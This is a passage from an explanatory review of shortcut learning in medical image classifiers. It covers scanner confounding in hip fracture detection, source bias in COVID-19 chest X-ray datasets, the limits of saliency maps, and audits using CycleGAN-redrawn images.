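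Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the classifier was predicting fractures indirectly, through the associated variables. This is the most natural reading, but other causes may explain some of the drop. Older patients who have fallen may have worn or deformed hips that are harder to distinguish from broken ones. The software's labels also contained errors, and fractures it missed would be especially likely to enter the matched set labeled as non-fractures. The 411 images in the strictest set came from only 186 patients, so the confidence interval is probably somewhat too narrow if it treats the images as independent.

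The 0.52 also measures only one classifier's performance, not all the information in the radiographs. When the researchers added image features to a model that already had the patient and process variables, its AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. According to the preprint, false alarms fell from 1,424 to 853, while fractures found fell only from 185 to 172. The image features therefore added some information. It could have been signs of fracture, or a better measure of something the hospital had recorded poorly, such as body mass index, which the researchers had to estimate for some patients.

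### How much of this was the scanner?

The steps in the fall of 0.25 may not separate the effects of patient traits from those of hospital processes, which include the scanner. Matching on age and sex accounted for 0.01 of the fall, adding the other patient traits for 0.09, and adding hospital processes for 0.15. But the researchers found that matching on patient traits also made fractures equally common on the two main scanners, even though the scanner was not yet a matching variable. They think this is because hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different places. Some of the 0.09 may therefore be due to the scanner, and some of the 0.15 to the department, the priority of the order or the technician.

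The researchers did not build a test set matched on the scanner alone, or on everything except the scanner. Either test set would have helped, but neither would have isolated the scanner's effect. Matching patients on the scanner also makes their departments and symptoms more similar, so a fall in the AUC could come from any of the three. The AUC might also barely fall if another cue was enough without the scanner.

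The experiment is good evidence that the classifier depended on a combination of variables, and the scanner is a strong candidate for one of them. Saying that the classifier detects the scanner goes beyond this evidence. It also suggests the wrong fix, because a hospital that switched to a single scanner model would still have patients who fell, urgent orders and different departments.

### Counting the same evidence twice

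For a system that makes the diagnosis by itself, using these variables may be harmless or even helpful. The trouble starts when a doctor combines its score with what they already know. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with Naive Bayes, a rule that treats pieces of evidence as independent:

odds of fracture = initial odds × strength of image evidence × strength of other evidence

Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the image score is high only because the image shows signs of the same fall. The rule counts the fall twice, so it multiplies the odds by nine instead of three.

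In the simulation, combining the image score with patient traits in this way gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. With process variables added, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, and the image score still improved on the patient data alone. But double counting makes the estimated probabilities too extreme, and much of that harm might not show up in the AUC, which measures only ranking.

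### A classifier that passed the same test

*Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 for a model trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. When Badgeley and colleagues matched that model's test patients in the same way, the AUC stayed at 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.0. This weakens the objection that matched patients are too hard to classify.

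The two projects differed in almost every respect.

| | Mount Sinai | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 | 45,492 |
| Share with fractures | 3% | About 12% |
| Source of labels | Software reading radiologists' notes | Surgical records and reports, corrected by a radiologist |
| Area of the X-ray used | Whole image | Hip joint |
| Input size in pixels | 299 × 299 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
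| What the researchers trained | A final layer on ten compressed features | The whole network |

Badgeley and colleagues suggest that cropping to the hip may have removed confounding cues at the edges of the image. That is possible, but a chest X-ray's origin could be identified from tiny squares at its center, which suggests that a crop would not hide the scanner. Cropping also let the Adelaide team keep the bone at high resolution, which may have mattered more. Because everything changed at once, the comparison can't show which difference made the model robust.

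The Adelaide test was also easier to pass because the hospital had recorded fewer variables for matching, and according to the preprint these had weaker links to fracture. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) add in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* that the Adelaide dataset did not include the scanner models, so the matching probably could not balance them. Still, a shortcut can rank patients only as well as it predicts the disease. For the scanner alone to produce an AUC of 0.99, nearly all fractures would have to come from machines that took almost no other hip X-rays, which is implausible in a hospital.

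The 2022 audit found weaknesses that matching had not revealed. On 81 images from Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the share of fractures detected fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. To detect more than 95% again, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. The model still ranked the images well, but many fracture images from Stanford got much lower scores. Differences in scanners, patients or image processing could have caused this, but the researchers did not test which. The audit also found an error rate of 50% among six Adelaide cases with abnormal bones, compared with 2.5% overall.

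### When a classifier uses what it can read

The scanner could be identified from the image, but the fracture classifier may not have used that information. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) controlled the training data to test whether classifiers use the information that can be detected in an image. Using X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, they first trained networks to predict patient attributes.

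They then trained networks to diagnose heart failure. In the "skewed" training sets, an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, all the patients with heart failure were of one sex and all the others were of the other. In the comparison sets, the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated. They tested both kinds of network on 111 patients among whom the attribute did not predict heart failure. They redrew the test patients 1,000 times to see how often the skewed network did better, which should be rare if skewed training did harm.

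| Attribute | AUC for reading it | Redraws in which the skewed network did better |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 70% |
| Sex | 0.96 | 2% |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | 3% |
| Age of 63 or more | 0.72 | 20% |
| Race (Black or not) | 0.66 | Under 1% |

Training on data skewed by sex lowered the AUC for heart failure from 0.81 to 0.66. In a further comparison, a network trained on such data to detect heart failure had mostly learned to detect sex. Its scores separated the test patients by sex with an AUC of 0.92, but by heart failure with an AUC of only 0.59. The researchers found similar drops from sex-skewed training in two large public datasets, where the diagnosis was pneumonia.

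The networks detected pacemakers more easily than any other attribute, yet linking pacemakers to the diagnosis in the training data caused no measurable harm. The networks may have been able to detect pacemakers without using them for the diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because few patients had one. A network trained on the pacemaker-skewed data also had an AUC of only 0.55 in the further comparison, so the networks may have learned too little for a difference to show. The result for race is fragile too, because its training sets contained only about ten cases of heart failure.

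Selecting patients to create a skew also changes which patients a network learns from. Jabbour and colleagues therefore tested an artificial cue. They blurred every X-ray slightly, using one strength for patients with heart failure and another for the rest. This let them vary the link between blur and diagnosis while keeping the patients the same. Networks could tell the two strengths apart with an AUC of 0.98, 0.85 or 0.73, depending on the pair of filters. Tying the blur to the diagnosis significantly lowered performance for the two pairs that were easier to tell apart, but not for the hardest pair.

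Like the effect of a scanner, this blur covers the whole image and has no outline. The experiment suggests that a network will use such a cue if the cue is easy to detect and predicts the label in training. The Mount Sinai scanner was very easy to detect and was linked to fracture, although far less tightly than the blur was to heart failure. The fracture classifier therefore probably used the scanner, but this evidence does not measure how much.

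Jabbour and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained a network to recognise pneumonia in data without the skew, froze its features, and trained only the last layer to diagnose heart failure. With data skewed by age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. The Mount Sinai team had also trained only a last layer on frozen features, but their features came from a network trained on everyday photographs, and differences between scanners dominated those features after compression. Freezing the features helps only if they contain good signs of disease. In the blur experiments, the benefit shrank when the pneumonia data were also strongly skewed.

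### Separating the machine from the patient

Later work makes the ability to predict the scanner look even less informative. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tried to predict where brain scans came from, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.948, and features from the same network with random weights scored 0.956. The raw scans, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points and used without any network, scored 0.95. A high score can therefore reflect obvious differences between the images rather than what a network has learned to look for.

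Adjusting the features for age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score intact. But hospitals also differ in ways that nobody records, such as how much their patients move. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) has the same limitation as the hip study. Scanner identity had the highest influence score among the background variables in its models, but the analysis could not separate the scanner's effects from differences between the people scanned at different sites.

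Changing the scanner while keeping the subject the same avoids this problem. Rahbar describes a study in which Yamashita and colleagues scanned the same people at several sites and found that differences in equipment and in recruitment each had effects about as large as those of the psychiatric disorders under study. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) uses images of a phantom, an artificial model of human anatomy, from 13 CT scanners. This removes patient differences from the comparison, but the phantom also has no disease to diagnose.

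Pairing can also reveal differences that an ordinary comparison hides. In *SCORPION* (2025), a dataset of tissue images, the colours from different scanners overlapped heavily when the researchers plotted all the images together, but most scanners were clearly distinguishable when they compared images of the same tissue. The equivalent for hip X-rays would be to image the same patients on two machines and measure how much the fracture score changed. That would test the scanner's effect directly, but it would expose patients to extra radiation.

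Without paired images, researchers can at least check the classifier as well as its features. *Parcel2Progression* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's diagnosis, tests separately whether the features encode variables such as age and scanner manufacturer and whether those variables affect the predictions. It also includes a model given only such background variables, which did worse than the model using brain scans. In the Mount Sinai study, by contrast, process variables predicted better than the image.

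Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, divide each of the classifier's decisions exactly into contributions from a few groups of learned features. They flag a group as a possible shortcut if its strongest link is to a variable such as the patient's position, but write that a flag "only names a suspect". When they planted a shortcut, it appeared in one group, and removing that group raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on images where the shortcut was misleading.

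Such checks still depend on what hospitals record. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) reports a radiology trainee's observation that X-rays from different machines differ in texture because their software processes the images differently. Datasets may list only the manufacturer, but two devices from one company can use different software. Researchers who matched patients by manufacturer would therefore not have controlled for differences in image processing between that company's devices.

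## COVID-19 datasets recognised with the lungs blacked out

In the data used for many early COVID-19 detectors, the collection an image came from indicated the diagnosis almost completely, whereas the scanner in the Mount Sinai hip data was only a partial clue. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the centre of chest X-rays with a black square and found that a network could still tell the collections apart. A detector could therefore have scored well with most of the lungs hidden, but this doesn't prove that the published detectors ignored the lungs.

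### Positives from one collection, negatives from another

In early 2020, few hospitals had released X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Many researchers used a public collection started by Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, which gathered images from scientific papers, websites and doctors around the world. They took their negative cases from older datasets. Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with 50 images of healthy people from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle images all showed children, so a network could have separated the two groups by the size of the rib cage. It would still have scored well, because the test images came from the same two sources as the training images.

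Castiglioni and colleagues collected their own images of patients with and without COVID-19 and obtained an AUC of 0.80 on an independent test set. Maguolo and Nanni point out that this is much worse than other published results, but that the study avoids the problem of recognising the source of the images.

Pooling datasets was common. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, reviewed 201 peer-reviewed papers and found that 68% used the Cohen collection and 60% used datasets from before the pandemic. About a third used "remixes", combinations of other datasets released under a new name. They identified more than 100 public COVID-19 X-ray datasets, of which only nine had enough documentation for a proper assessment of bias. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure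 for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, surveyed 46 papers that reported accuracy above 90%. According to their tables, 26 used the Cohen collection, 20 the Kaggle images of children, and 17 both.

Remixes can also make an external test less independent than it looks. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe a study that trained a model on the Cohen collection and validated it on images from a hospital in Hannover that were already in the Cohen collection.

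A systematic review of models for X-rays and CT scans found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020. After screening, the reviewers examined 62 in detail and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. They rated 55 of the 62 as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect. In 48, the researchers tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data, and 16 used images of children as controls. These counts measure how often the conditions for a shortcut existed, not how often a model used one.

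### Covering the centre of the image

Maguolo and Nanni used the Cohen collection, which then had 144 frontal X-rays, and took negatives from the NIH dataset, Stanford's CheXpert and the Kaggle images of children. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a square in the centre. A square 300 pixels wide hides 300²/360², or about 69%, of a square image. They then resized everything to 227 by 227 pixels and trained AlexNet, a 2012 image network, to identify which dataset each image came from.

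They divided the Cohen images into 11 groups and tested on each group in turn, after training on the other ten. As far as the records allowed, they kept all images uploaded by the same doctor in one group, so that the network could not succeed just by recognising a particular hospital or machine. They ran the experiment with three sizes of square. The table gives the range of AUCs for telling pairs of collections apart.

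| Side of the square, in pixels | Share of a square image hidden | AUC, lowest to highest pair | Cohen images correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 69% | 0.928–0.999 | 88 of 144 |
| 270 | 56% | 0.921–0.999 | 90 of 144 |
| 240, with contrast and proportions adjusted | 44%, plus cropped strips | 0.921–0.997 | 59 of 144 |

With the largest square covering the lungs, the AUC for separating Cohen images from those in another dataset was 0.928 for NIH, 0.987 for CheXpert and 0.993 for Kaggle. In a study that took all its positives from Cohen and all its negatives from one of the other three datasets, the same scores would have counted as success at detecting COVID-19. For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for detecting pneumonia in the NIH dataset with the lungs visible.

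These figures are AUCs, although Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe the result as accuracy above 90%. At the largest square size, the network identified the correct source for only 61% of the Cohen images. It still ranked them well because it rarely classified images from other sources as Cohen images. The CheXpert figures are also less certain than they look, because the published totals imply that the test included only 33 different CheXpert images.

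The square did not hide everything in the lungs, and it hid less of an oblong image. If an image measures 360 by 432 pixels, the largest square the researchers used covers 58% of it. The square may also have added a cue to the original image's proportions. The researchers resized images to 227 by 227 pixels, which would have turned the black square in this example into a rectangle of about 189 by 158 pixels, with a shape that depended on those proportions.

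In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) applied masks that followed the outline of the lungs to several datasets, including PadChest. One dataset combined 424 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with 4,878 CheXpert images of patients without pneumonia. On this dataset, removing the lungs had little effect on the network's performance. Performance also did not improve when they started with only the lungs and gradually added the rest of the image. The first result agrees with the one from the black squares, and the second shows that the lung area alone was also enough. The experiment can't show whether the network, given only the lungs, was recognising COVID-19 or the source of the image.

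### Testing contrast, proportions and text

Maguolo and Nanni suspected that contrast and image proportions revealed which dataset an image came from. The CheXpert images seemed to have much stronger contrast than the others, and the collections contained images of different proportions. The researchers therefore equalised contrast across small areas of each image and cropped the top and bottom so that the height was 90% to 100% of the width. The AUCs still ranged from 0.921 to 0.997.

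This suggests that the named artifacts were not the whole cue, but the comparison has two flaws. The square was only 240 pixels wide in this run, which left more of the area around the centre visible. That could have made up for whatever the network lost when the researchers adjusted the contrast and proportions. The adjustments were also incomplete, because equalising contrast does not make two scanners' images identical and the crop left some variation in shape.

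When the researchers reduced the black square from 300 to 270 pixels for the second run, none of the six AUCs rose, and the one for Cohen against CheXpert fell from 0.987 to 0.965. Seeing more of the image should not make the task harder, so a change of about 0.02 may reflect chance differences between training runs. From the second run to the third, no AUC changed by more than 0.016, but the number of Cohen images correctly named fell from 90 to 59, and the share of correct answers for NIH images fell from 97% to 83%. Contrast and proportions may therefore have been part of the cue. To find out, the researchers would have had to keep the square the same and change one property at a time. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues changed only the contrast in a masking experiment on PadChest, using the same equalisation method, and found no difference.

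Printed text was another suspected cue. The team behind *COVID-Net*, one of the best-known early detectors, cropped the top 8% of each image before training to reduce the amount of text. This leaves most of the border in place, and a network can recognise the source without text. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) cropped images closely around the lungs and put black patches over both top corners, where markers usually appear. Their network still identified the correct source among four datasets 99.28% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

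### Leaving out a whole collection

A common remedy is to test a detector on a collection it was not trained on. Maguolo and Nanni tried this with the centre of the images still blacked out. They trained AlexNet to separate Cohen images from two of the negative collections, then tested it on new Cohen images and the third negative collection. They grouped the Cohen images by doctor, as before, or only by patient.

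| Negative collection left out | AUC, grouped by doctor | AUC, grouped by patient |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Kaggle | 0.36 | 0.42 |

These scores are far below those for naming the source, so much of what the network had learned did not carry over to a new collection. With most of the lungs hidden, a fair test should give a score near 0.5. The 0.68 means that cues outside the lungs still gave the network some advantage in this stricter test. The 0.36 is also well away from 0.5, because in 64% of pairs the network gave a child's X-ray from Kaggle a higher COVID-19 score than a Cohen image.

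Maguolo and Nanni argue that the Cohen collection has no distinctive style because its images come from all over the world, so the network learned to recognise the negative collections and treated everything else as COVID-19. Consistent with this, the network labelled nearly every image in this experiment as COVID-19. In a plot of its internal features, the Cohen images were also closer to each of the other collections than those collections were to one another. If they are right, the cue was the absence of anything typical of the negative images, and looking for a mark on the COVID-19 images would have missed it. However, the evidence comes from one small network and 144 COVID-19 images, and the results have no confidence intervals.

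### Recognising the source from the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni call their results a minimum, because the black square also hid differences between the collections that were unrelated to disease. Dack and Dai's experiments suggest that these hidden differences are substantial. They took 100,000 images from each of the four datasets that Compton and colleagues had distinguished using tiny central squares, saved them all in the same format with the same compression setting, and kept each patient's images in either the training or the test set. A network still identified the source correctly 98.96% of the time when everything except the lungs, heart and nearby vessels was blacked out. Cropping images to the lungs would therefore not remove the shortcut.

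To find out what the network was using, Dack and Dai shuffled all the pixels in each image, which destroys shape and texture but preserves the number of pixels at each brightness level. The network's score fell to 58 out of 100 for the images of the lungs and heart, and to 63 for the cropped images. Shuffling larger patches, which leaves the texture inside each patch intact, lowered the scores only to 96 and 98. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture are the main cues and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant.

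The first half of this conclusion fits the results better than the second. A network given only thin white outlines of 14 anatomical structures, with no brightness or texture from the X-ray, still identified the source correctly 88.6% of the time. Shape was sufficient for most images, even if it was not necessary when texture was available. The outlines may differ between sources because of the patients, their position or the software that drew them. Either shape or texture may therefore have been enough, as with the invented marker and border.

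### Detectors that saw the whole image

AlexNet could identify an image's source dataset from the area outside the lungs, but this does not show that a detector given whole images would use that information. The researchers had hidden the centre of each image during both training and testing, so AlexNet had only the edges to use.

Testing detectors on images from new hospitals comes closer to showing what these models used. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) retrained three published detectors, including COVID-Net, to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. They used COVIDx, a dataset combined from five repositories. The detectors were 86% to 88% accurate on test images from COVIDx, but only 22% to 45% accurate on images from a hospital trust in Leeds. Labelling every Leeds patient as having COVID-19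 would have been 45% accurate.

Recognising the source probably explains much of this drop, but the make-up of the classes also contributed. The "pneumonia" class in COVIDx included many other lung conditions, and only 264 of its 4,305 images from one large repository were originally labelled pneumonia. The "normal" class excluded patients with other lung problems, so it was easier to recognise than the equivalent group in Leeds. Harkness and colleagues also noticed disk-shaped markers on the COVID-19 images from one repository, ActualMed. This obvious artifact cannot account for most of the 3,027 COVID-19 cases in the training data, because ActualMed has only 238 images in total.

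In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) removed several suspected shortcuts before training. They used images of adults instead of children, avoided low-quality images copied from publications, and cropped the images to the lungs to remove most of the text. They then trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. The perfect score comes from only 30 images, but the gap between the two scores is too large to dismiss.

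The researchers repeated the experiment with COVID-19 and pneumonia images from the same regional health system in Valencia, prepared by the same team. This time the AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that reducing the differences between the two sources may have made the network more likely to learn signs of disease, but it still lost most of its advantage over chance on unfamiliar sources. The two datasets also still differed, since the PadChest images used for pneumonia date from 2009 to 2017, before the pandemic.

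Further training intended to repair a network can easily restore the shortcut. The researchers took a network that had not seen the Spanish COVID-19 images or the CheXpert pneumonia images and trained it further on 80 of each. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish images and from 12% to 94% on the CheXpert images. They suggest that the extra training helped the network ignore irrelevant differences between sources. But all the new positives came from one source and all the new negatives from another, so learning to recognise those two sources would have produced the same improvement. Saliency maps did not show which explanation was correct. Testing this requires altering whole images, as DeGrave and colleagues did in their audit with generated images.

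## COVID-19 detectors audited with generated images

To find out what a COVID-19 detector uses in a whole X-ray, researchers have to change the X-ray and run the detector again. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this in their 2021 audit, first with images redrawn by another network and then with images they edited by hand. The named artifact is the writing on the film. A heading in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reduces the question to COVID-19 or "just an arrow". The audit found that detectors depended on written text, but it also found signs that they used other cues, including the corners of the image and the patient's position.

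### Rebuilding the detectors

DeGrave and Janizek were medical students pursuing computer science doctorates in Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington. They could not just download the published detectors, because research teams usually released instructions for making a model rather than the trained model. Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce many different networks. The students designed one network to represent those in dozens of studies, then varied it slightly. According to Physics World, they audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays.

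One unlucky training run can't explain results from so many models. But these results describe a typical detector of that period, so a particular published detector could have behaved somewhat differently.

The network's design had little effect on performance, while Janizek said that changing the data had a "very sizable impact". This makes sense if the problem was in the training data, where an image's source revealed the diagnosis. The Allen School, the university's computer science school, quotes Janizek as saying that the usual remedies for weaker associations fail when the association is perfect. Such remedies generally need some exceptions, such as an image of a COVID-19 patient from the "negative" source, and these datasets had none.

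### Testing on images from elsewhere

The team tested the detectors on held-back images from the original sources, then on a second dataset representing new hospitals. Performance stayed high in the first test, but the Allen School reports that accuracy fell by half in the second. If half the patients in a test have COVID-19, a detector that drops from near-perfect accuracy to about 50% is no better than guessing.

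A fall in accuracy does not show which cue a model used, and part of this one could come from a threshold that did not suit the new images, as happened with the Adelaide hip fracture model at Stanford. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports the same problem in a network trained on NIH chest X-rays. With thresholds chosen at NIH, the network detected 42.4% of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) cases there but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC at Stanford was still 0.83.

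The team also used the second dataset to test a popular remedy, taking all images from a single region so that positive and negative images should differ less in ways unrelated to disease. New detectors trained on this dataset showed a similar drop in performance on outside images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues got a comparable result with data from one health system in Valencia.

A region contains many hospitals, and even wards within one hospital can differ in their machines and rates of illness, as Mount Sinai's did. The single-region detectors may have used such differences. The drop doesn't show which ones, and the outside patients may also have been harder to diagnose. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. That would weaken the link between hospital and diagnosis, but one between ward and diagnosis could remain.

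### Where the saliency maps pointed

The team then used saliency maps to look for the cues. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted laterality markers, arrows, image corners or the diaphragm (the muscle under the lungs), with or without the lungs. Janizek warned that a detector may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

Writing on the film can't easily explain all of this. A corner may contain a marker, but also a border or empty background. The diaphragm normally has no writing on it. Its height depends on how deeply the patient has breathed in and whether they are standing or lying down, and some diseases also change it. A hot spot there could reflect a shortcut based on the patient's position or a sign of illness.

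The auditors used the maps to form suspicions about a model. Developers also offer them as a safeguard for individual patients, assuming that a doctor will notice when the hot spot is in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the location of the hot spots reveals wrong predictions. They trained two networks on NIH images, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, and tested them on 25,554 radiographs: 21,834 from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to 12 findings per radiograph, each network made 303,768 decisions. There were many errors to detect, since between 47% and 66% of the positive predictions were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

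The researchers summarised each map with a number they call enrichment:

*E* = share of the map's total inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, *E* is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the whole image gives 1. The researchers again used AUC to measure how well *E* separated correct positive predictions from wrong ones. They compared *E* with the network's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the threshold. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121.

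| Test images | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment to a confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At NIH and Stanford, enrichment was no better than chance at detecting errors. In Hanoi it was somewhat informative, but adding it made error detection worse. The researchers had fitted the combined score at NIH, where predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, other things being equal. In Hanoi such predictions were more often right, so the score adjusted for concentration in the wrong direction. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. For the transformer, enrichment alone had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.54, and adding it changed the result by less than 0.005 at every site.

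The typical map of a wrong prediction looked reasonable. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong predictions. However, the maps were not very precise within the chest. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the abnormality that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

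A map centred on the chest therefore gives little reassurance about an individual patient. A cue such as contrast would also produce a map like that, because it covers the lungs too, but the study did not establish why particular predictions were wrong. Some of the errors at NIH were probably due to faulty labels. The researchers also tested only one way of summarising a map and did not ask doctors to read any. The audit's use of the maps is still largely sound, because a corner highlighted across many images is worth testing.

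### How a network learns to redraw an X-ray

Such a test would ideally use two X-rays of the same patient, one as it would look in the negative collection and one as it would look in the positive collection, but such pairs do not exist. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to translate between two collections of unpaired images, such as photographs of horses and photographs of zebras. The audit also used a GAN, though its details may have differed from CycleGAN's.

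CycleGAN trains four networks together. A generator *G* redraws negative X-rays to look positive, and a second generator *F* redraws positive ones to look negative. Each generator has an opponent, a discriminator, which learns to distinguish its output from real images. For *G* and its discriminator *D*, training uses this quantity:

average of log *D*(*y*) + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*x*)))

Here *x* is a real negative image, *y* is a real positive image, and *D* gives a number between 0 and 1 for how real an image looks. Training adjusts *D* to make the quantity larger and *G* to make it smaller. Whenever *D* detects a difference between redrawn images and real positives, *G* can improve only by removing that difference.

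On its own, this would allow *G* to ignore the patient and return any convincing positive X-ray. CycleGAN therefore includes a penalty for failing to recover the original on the way back:

average of |*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*| + average of |*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|

The bars stand for the total difference between two images, pixel by pixel. Zhu and colleagues gave this penalty ten times the weight of the other terms. The penalty encourages the generators to keep whatever they don't need to change.

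The researchers never tell the networks which differences matter. If most positive images have a dark border, a redrawn image without one is easy to spot, so *G* learns to draw the border. The same goes for the typeface of a marker, the contrast of the film or the angle of the shoulders. Researchers can then compare each original with its redrawn version and look for changes that nobody had listed in advance. People still have to describe these changes in words, which dermatologists did in a later audit of skin cancer classifiers.

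The patient's position shows what generated images can add. The Allen School lists it, along with text markers, among the dataset-specific features that the detectors used. A saliency map might show position only as a hot spot on the diaphragm or a shoulder, while a generated image can show the body itself shifting.

Redrawn images may understate differences in how patients were positioned. Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN often succeeded at changing colour or texture but had little success at changing shape. When they trained it to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the dogs. If a similar network changed the text and contrast of an X-ray but left the body where it was, that would be weak evidence that patients in the two collections were positioned alike.

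### Do the redrawn images change the verdict?

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested whether the detectors used these differences by feeding the redrawn images back to them. DeGrave told Physics World that this "would typically fool those networks" into assigning the images to the opposite class, and concluded that the detectors had looked at the features the generative network was changing.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish X-rays of healthy lungs from X-rays with the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia. It classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. They then redrew 2,972 test images with an ordinary CycleGAN, and with a version whose training also penalised the generators whenever the classifier did not give a redrawn image the opposite label. The table shows how often redrawing changed the classifier's label.

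| Original images | Ordinary CycleGAN | Classifier included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 34.58% | 99.77% |
| Cloudy areas | 42.43% | 87.19% |
| All | 37.75% | 94.68% |

The ordinary CycleGAN failed to change most of the classifier's predictions, so its images must have lacked much of what the classifier used. All the X-rays in that study came from one dataset. The COVID-19 collections differed in many ways besides disease, so a generative network had more differences to copy, which may explain why the detectors misclassified the audit's images so often.

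A higher rate is not necessarily better evidence, because a generator trained against a classifier can succeed by finding small changes that the classifier happens to be sensitive to, even if they play no part in its ordinary predictions. DeGrave describes how the team "went back" to the original networks with the finished images, which suggests that the audit avoided this problem.

### Many changes at once

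DeGrave's conclusion holds for the changes taken together. Suppose a redrawn X-ray has a new marker, a darker border, stronger contrast and a slightly rotated body, and the detector now classifies it as positive. At least one of these changes mattered, perhaps in combination with others, but the rest may have had no effect. The image shows the range of features that could make up the cue, but not how much each contributes.

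A network that translates images may also change the signs of disease in them. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated this with brain scans. They trained CycleGANs to convert one type of MRI scan into another, using 11 sets of target images in which the share with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. They then ran the converted scans through a separate classifier that was about 80% accurate on ordinary test scans. It found tumours more often when more of the target images had them. When no target images had tumours, the CycleGAN erased tumours from the scans of patients who had them.

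In the COVID-19 audit, the positive images presumably contained more diseased lungs than the negative ones. An image redrawn as "positive" could therefore have gained some haze in the lungs along with its new marker, and a detector that responded to the haze would have been using a legitimate sign of disease. The changed verdicts alone can't rule this out, so the case that the detectors relied heavily on shortcuts also depends on their poor results on outside images.

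Even tools designed to make a single change to an image tend to make several. Two radiology readers examined 800 X-rays, each edited by *RoentMod* to add one requested finding. An enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images meant to show edema, where it is medically plausible, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. If a classifier then raises its score for an enlarged heart, the higher score may be correct for the edited image.

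Some changes in generated images are too faint to see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became plain grey on the map, yet the network restored the dots exactly when it converted the map back into a photograph, because it had stored them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Training encourages this by penalizing the network for failing to recover the original, since a map has no visible place for such details. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

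A redrawn X-ray could contain a faint pattern like this, and a detector could react to it while the researchers attribute the changed verdict to the visible new marker. They could test this by lightly compressing the redrawn image before giving it to the detector. If the verdict returned to the original, the faint pattern would be a more likely cause than the marker.

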